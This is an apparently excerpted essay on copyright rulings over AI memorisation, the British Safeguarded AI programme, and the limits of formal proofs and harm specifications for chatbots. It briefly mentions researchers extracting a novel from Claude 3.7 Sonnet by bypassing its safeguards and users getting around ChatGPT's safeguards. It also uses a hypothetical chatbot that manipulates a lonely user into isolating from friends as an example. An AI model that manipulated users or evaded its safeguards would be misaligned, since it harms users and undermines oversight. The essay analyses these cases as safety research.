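Near access-freeness also does not cover what a model stores, and courts disagree about whether that matters. In November 2025 the photo agency Getty Images lost most of a British case against Stability AI. Getty had argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an unlawful copy of its pictures. The High Court rejected this argument in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). According to IRIS Merlin, a European media law service, the court ruled that the model's weights store no copy and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" it learned in training.

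One week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a lawsuit over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it gave them to users. A German exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, it made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form.

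Different facts may explain part of the conflict. The British judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures, while OpenAI's model could reproduce the lyrics. Research also shows that models vary greatly in what they store. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the open models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial chatbots and recovered 76.8% of the same novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

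Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI has appealed the German ruling, and in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expects the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticises the Munich court for stretching the meaning of reproduction and undermining the European exception for data mining.

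The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled largely against the American music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards information but still holds a recognisable song. The court examined American fair use at length and found no exception that covered Suno, which had circumvented YouTube's restrictions to download the songs.

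If the Munich view prevails, a near access-free model could infringe copyright in Germany without reproducing a lyric for a user, because the law would also cover a copy stored in the model. Differential privacy would be more useful in that case, except for popular songs that appear many times in the training data.

### What a proof could offer, and what artists want

In a lawsuit, a sound guarantee could support expert evidence that an accidental copy was very unlikely, but it couldn't show that a particular output was lawful. Cohen also proposes that the developer compensate the copyright holder if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could check. By contrast, OpenAI's promise to cover customers' copyright costs excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other products, so a court may have to reconstruct how someone made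 a picture. Cohen's rule would be simpler, but the developer would have to use differential privacy and try to make its data golden.

Developers face growing pressure in Europe to prevent copied output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A better guarantee against copying would help developers respond to this pressure, but it would do much less for many of the artists who object to generative AI.

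Copyright protects particular works but not an artist's style. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare outputs with single works, so a model influenced by an illustrator's whole career, but not by any single picture, does not violate their definition. A customer could use such a model to get new pictures in that illustrator's style. The companies in the car-photo case similarly argue that their outputs copy only a photographic "look".

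The definitions don't require consent or payment either. A golden dataset can include a painting whose owner refused permission, as long as nothing else in it derives from that painting. Artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney and others in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, but the main hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Companies can also make private deals, such as the licensing agreement with OpenAI that Getty announced in June 2026. Gould (2026) writes in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the agreement raises questions about the fair treatment of artists.

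A proof could even make the loss of work worse. Some clients still hire illustrators partly because they fear a lawsuit over generated pictures, and a reliable guarantee against copying would remove that reason.

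## Proofs of safety: the British Safeguarded AI programme

Proofs about privacy and copying limit what a model can leak from its training data, but most harm from AI has other causes. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to prove that AI systems would act safely in settings such as electricity grids. By May 2026 the programme had turned mainly to proofs about software. Proofs have become much easier to find because AI can now write them. But every proof needs a specification, and it is very hard to write one that rules out a demeaning joke or a manipulative conversation.

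### Proving a small program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It starts with the first number, reads the others one at a time, and switches whenever it meets a larger one. The specification has two conditions:

- The result is one of the numbers in the list.
- No number in the list is larger than the result.

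The proof shows that both conditions hold at every stage for the part of the list the program has read so far. They hold after the first number, because the program has read nothing else. If they hold after ten numbers, they also hold after eleven, because the program switches to the eleventh number if it is larger and otherwise keeps the one it has. The conditions therefore hold at the end of a list of any length, whereas testing could cover only some of the infinitely many possible lists.

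If the programmer forgets the first condition, a program that adds up the numbers would meet the specification for any list of positive numbers. Given 3, 8 and 5, it returns 16, and no number in the list is larger than 16. The proof is valid, but the specification left out part of what the programmer wanted.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for provable safety, describes a more advanced case in *Provably Safe AI*. A model had learned to add, but nobody knew how it did so. An automated tool worked out the method and wrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but thinks it makes it easier to defend a law banning the most advanced AI unless its developer can state a quantitative limit on the danger.

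### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending such proofs from programs to their effects on the world. A "guaranteed safe" system would have three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
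- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather. The specification would include traffic rules, and the verifier would show that the car obeys them in every situation the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

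A guarantee of this kind is only as good as its world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A proof covering 1,000 steps gives at least a 90% chance of safety when *ε* is 1 in 10,000, but only 37% when *ε* is 1 in 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The world model would have to be very detailed, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to identify beliefs inside a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list, as one option, a logical specification in which a trained model stands in for a human concept,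 but they rank it below specifications in which a person has audited every part.

### From gatekeepers to secure software

David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, was the first director of ARIA's programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task. On its first web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency promised guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA imagined a secure facility that would contain the most capable AI and use it to produce narrower systems with proofs of safety. It planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning.

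ARIA cancelled that award after announcing a change of direction in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so the agency saw less reason to train special models to use its mathematical tools and more reason to improve the tools. It later dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. According to the updated *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved one of the programme's early hypotheses, that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available.

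In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in a programme thesis also called *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million now goes to an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Another aim of the 2024 plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

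Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because proofs about software have already worked there. In an American military research programme, verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was that the proof work grew too quickly as systems got larger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also expects AI coding agents to make such proofs cheaper and more widely available. If the tools mature, Ammann wants to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027.

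This plan does cover one kind of generated content, computer code. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. Whether the new program meets the specification doesn't depend on who reads the code or how they feel about it.

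The thesis lists many possible applications, from cryptography to vaccine supply chains, but no public chatbots or image generators. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives a general reason for this gap. Formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because there is usually no formula for them.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

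Ammann suggests that a specification of harm might set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This could mean comparing the overall rate of bad outcomes with and without the system, or comparing each person's outcome with what would otherwise have happened to that person. An example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions.

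Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of those die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For 100 patients, the results are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
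| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments cut deaths from 50 to 20, so a specification that compares overall rates can't tell them apart. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues define harm as the average of

max(0, *U*_default − *U*_actual),

where *U* is how well off a person is, here 1 for alive and 0 for dead. *U*_actual describes what happened, and *U*_default describes what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment. The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Taking the maximum stops the 40 people whom treatment 2 saves from cancelling out the ten it kills. A specification that limited harm to 0.05 would allow only treatment 1.

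A clinical trial can't measure this harm directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated. If half of patients recover without treatment and 20% die with treatment 2, the number harmed could be from 0 to 20 in 100. The figure of 10 assumes that the treatment is equally likely to kill people who would have recovered without it and people who would not. A verifier would therefore need a model of cause and effect as well as the death rates.

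Someone also has to choose the default action. Doing nothing is a poor default for judging a doctor who negligently fails to treat a patient, so Richens and colleagues allow others, such as following clinical guidelines. But suppose a doctor follows the guidelines by prescribing the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so under Richens and colleagues' definition the prescription caused no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise this problem in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and replace the default action with a default level of well-being. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one.

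Richens and colleagues reply that asking whether the drug itself does harm means comparing it with no treatment, and this comparison does find harm. That resolves the example only once someone has decided what the question means. Setting a default level of well-being takes just as much judgment. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. They would say that the diner harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The waiter loses the same amount of money in both cases. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and accept that "reasonable people can disagree" about the default.

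### Specifying a demeaning joke

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's jokes about social groups are harmless. Ammann's suggestion and the counterfactual definition lead to something like

P(*W*_silence − *W*_joke > *t*) ≤ 0.001,

where *W* is a person's well-being after the chatbot stays silent or tells the joke, and *t* is the smallest loss that counts as harm. The formula is perfectly clear until the developer tries to say whose well-being it covers. The user asked for the joke and may enjoy it. The person it hurts may be a member of the mocked group who sees a copy a week later, so the world model would have to predict where the joke will travel.

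The threshold *t* is also a problem because much of the damage from demeaning jokes is to a group's standing, which one joke changes very little. Each of a million jokes could meet the specification even if together they did serious damage. The developer could lower *t* until a single joke failed, but then almost any remark that mildly annoyed somebody would also fail. Limiting the jokes' total effect would require a comparison with a world in which the chatbot had told none of them.

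Using silence as the baseline can also be too lenient. If the user would have found the same joke on a website a minute later, they would have been no better off had the chatbot stayed silent, so the formula counts no harm. Philosophers call this problem preemption. A thief who steals someone's golf clubs has harmed the owner even if another thief was about to take them. Richens and colleagues deal with this by leaving selected causal chains out of the comparison, such as the one involving the second thief. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of cause that can hold the second thief's actual behaviour fixed. Either method could count the joke as harmful, but a developer using the first must justify leaving out the website, and one using the second must still choose a default.

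The developer could avoid these questions by using a toxicity classifier. The program would send a reply only if the classifier scored it below 0.1, and would otherwise send a fixed refusal. A short proof could show that, for every possible prompt, the user receives either a reply that scored below 0.1 or the refusal. The proof would be valid, but users could still be harmed, because a politely worded joke can demean people and still get a low score. Like the program that added up the list, the chatbot would meet a specification that left out what the developer cared about.

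### Specifying a manipulative chat

Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely user to cancel plans with friends and keep talking to it. To rule out this harm, a specification needs a standard for judging whether the user's life is worse as a result. It can't simply forbid the chatbot from changing people's decisions, because that would also rule out good advice.

Manipulation can change a user's preferences, which makes them a difficult standard for measuring harm. Someone who has come to prefer the chatbot to friends may be content with an evening spent talking to it, so a measure based on preferences after the chat would show no harm. Using preferences from before the chat avoids this problem, but then a smoker who had no wish to quit might count as harmed if accurate medical facts from the chatbot persuaded them to. Beckers and colleagues point out a similar choice when a parent refuses to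 give a child ice cream, and they allow the parent's view of the child's good to decide. A company that chose the standard for adult users would be making a controversial moral judgment, even if that judgment appeared only as *W* in a formula.

The world model would also have to describe how people react to words. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour might be impossible to interpret, so they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. This could work for a car, which can slow down enough to stop whichever way a pedestrian steps. In conversation, a set wide enough to cover every real user would include the reactions of people whom almost any sentence could upset, so perhaps only a system that said nothing could meet the specification. A narrower set would make a proof possible, but it might exclude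 the vulnerable users whom the specification was meant to protect.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered bugs in the program, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating all the software risk would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

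Dickson thinks the harms that worry people most are much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people therefore seems far out of reach. Misinformation from a chatbot looks even harder to model. The user might post a reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer can't know whose mind to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. A user also has no way to check that a proof describes the chatbot they are using over the internet.

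Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a milder criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of a range of approaches, but says that many papers promise too much from it.

Advocates reply that a world model can be incomplete and can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate models must be too. Some useful specifications are also much narrower than Dickson's examples. A commenter on his essay argued that it would already be valuable to prove that a DNA machine can't make certain known pathogens, even without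 a proof that its products are harmless.

The reply about narrow specifications is convincing for DNA machines, because experts can write a list of pathogens. It doesn't help much with chatbots, because nobody can list every manipulative conversation. The argument about dangerous plans doesn't apply to chatbots either. Seizing control of a power grid requires an accurate picture of the world, but a chatbot can insult or mislead people without predicting anything about them. Dickson's point about matching a proof to a system may be easier to address. Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems, and existing methods in cryptography and hardware security are relevant to it.

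### When proofs are cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described proof as a serious bottleneck, because even simple guarantees about software took highly specialised work. They hoped AI would take over much of this work, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results. A checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

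The checker can't verify that the specification was the right one. As AI produces more proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to examine carefully. Two years earlier, Dickson had argued that AI would help much more with finding proofs than with modelling the world or writing specifications.

In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) describes how this can go wrong even in mathematics. An AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than its user intended. Levine attributes the failure to a gap in the definition of what the tool should do. The same gap can do more damage in a system that recommends content. Its developers want it to benefit users, but they leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on the platform, so content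 that makes people angry or addicted can score well. A proof that the system met its target for time spent would not help those users.

Levine wants mathematicians to help define and measure properties of AI systems, such as how well engineers can understand and steer them. But Levine thinks that what AI ought to do, and who decides, are questions for "philosophy, ethics, economics, and politics". Ammann's thesis includes research on how the people affected by a system could discuss acceptable risks, and on formulas for combining their preferences. Such methods might help a city decide how much risk of a blackout to accept in return for cheaper electricity. But people disagree about what harm a demeaning joke does and who suffers it, and they would have to settle that before a formula could combine their preferences.

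Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing new ones, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For the program that finds the largest number, AI could show the programmer the list 3, 8 and 5, and the programmer would immediately see that 16 is the wrong answer. AI could also find a joke that one specification allows and another forbids, but people would still disagree about which specification was right.
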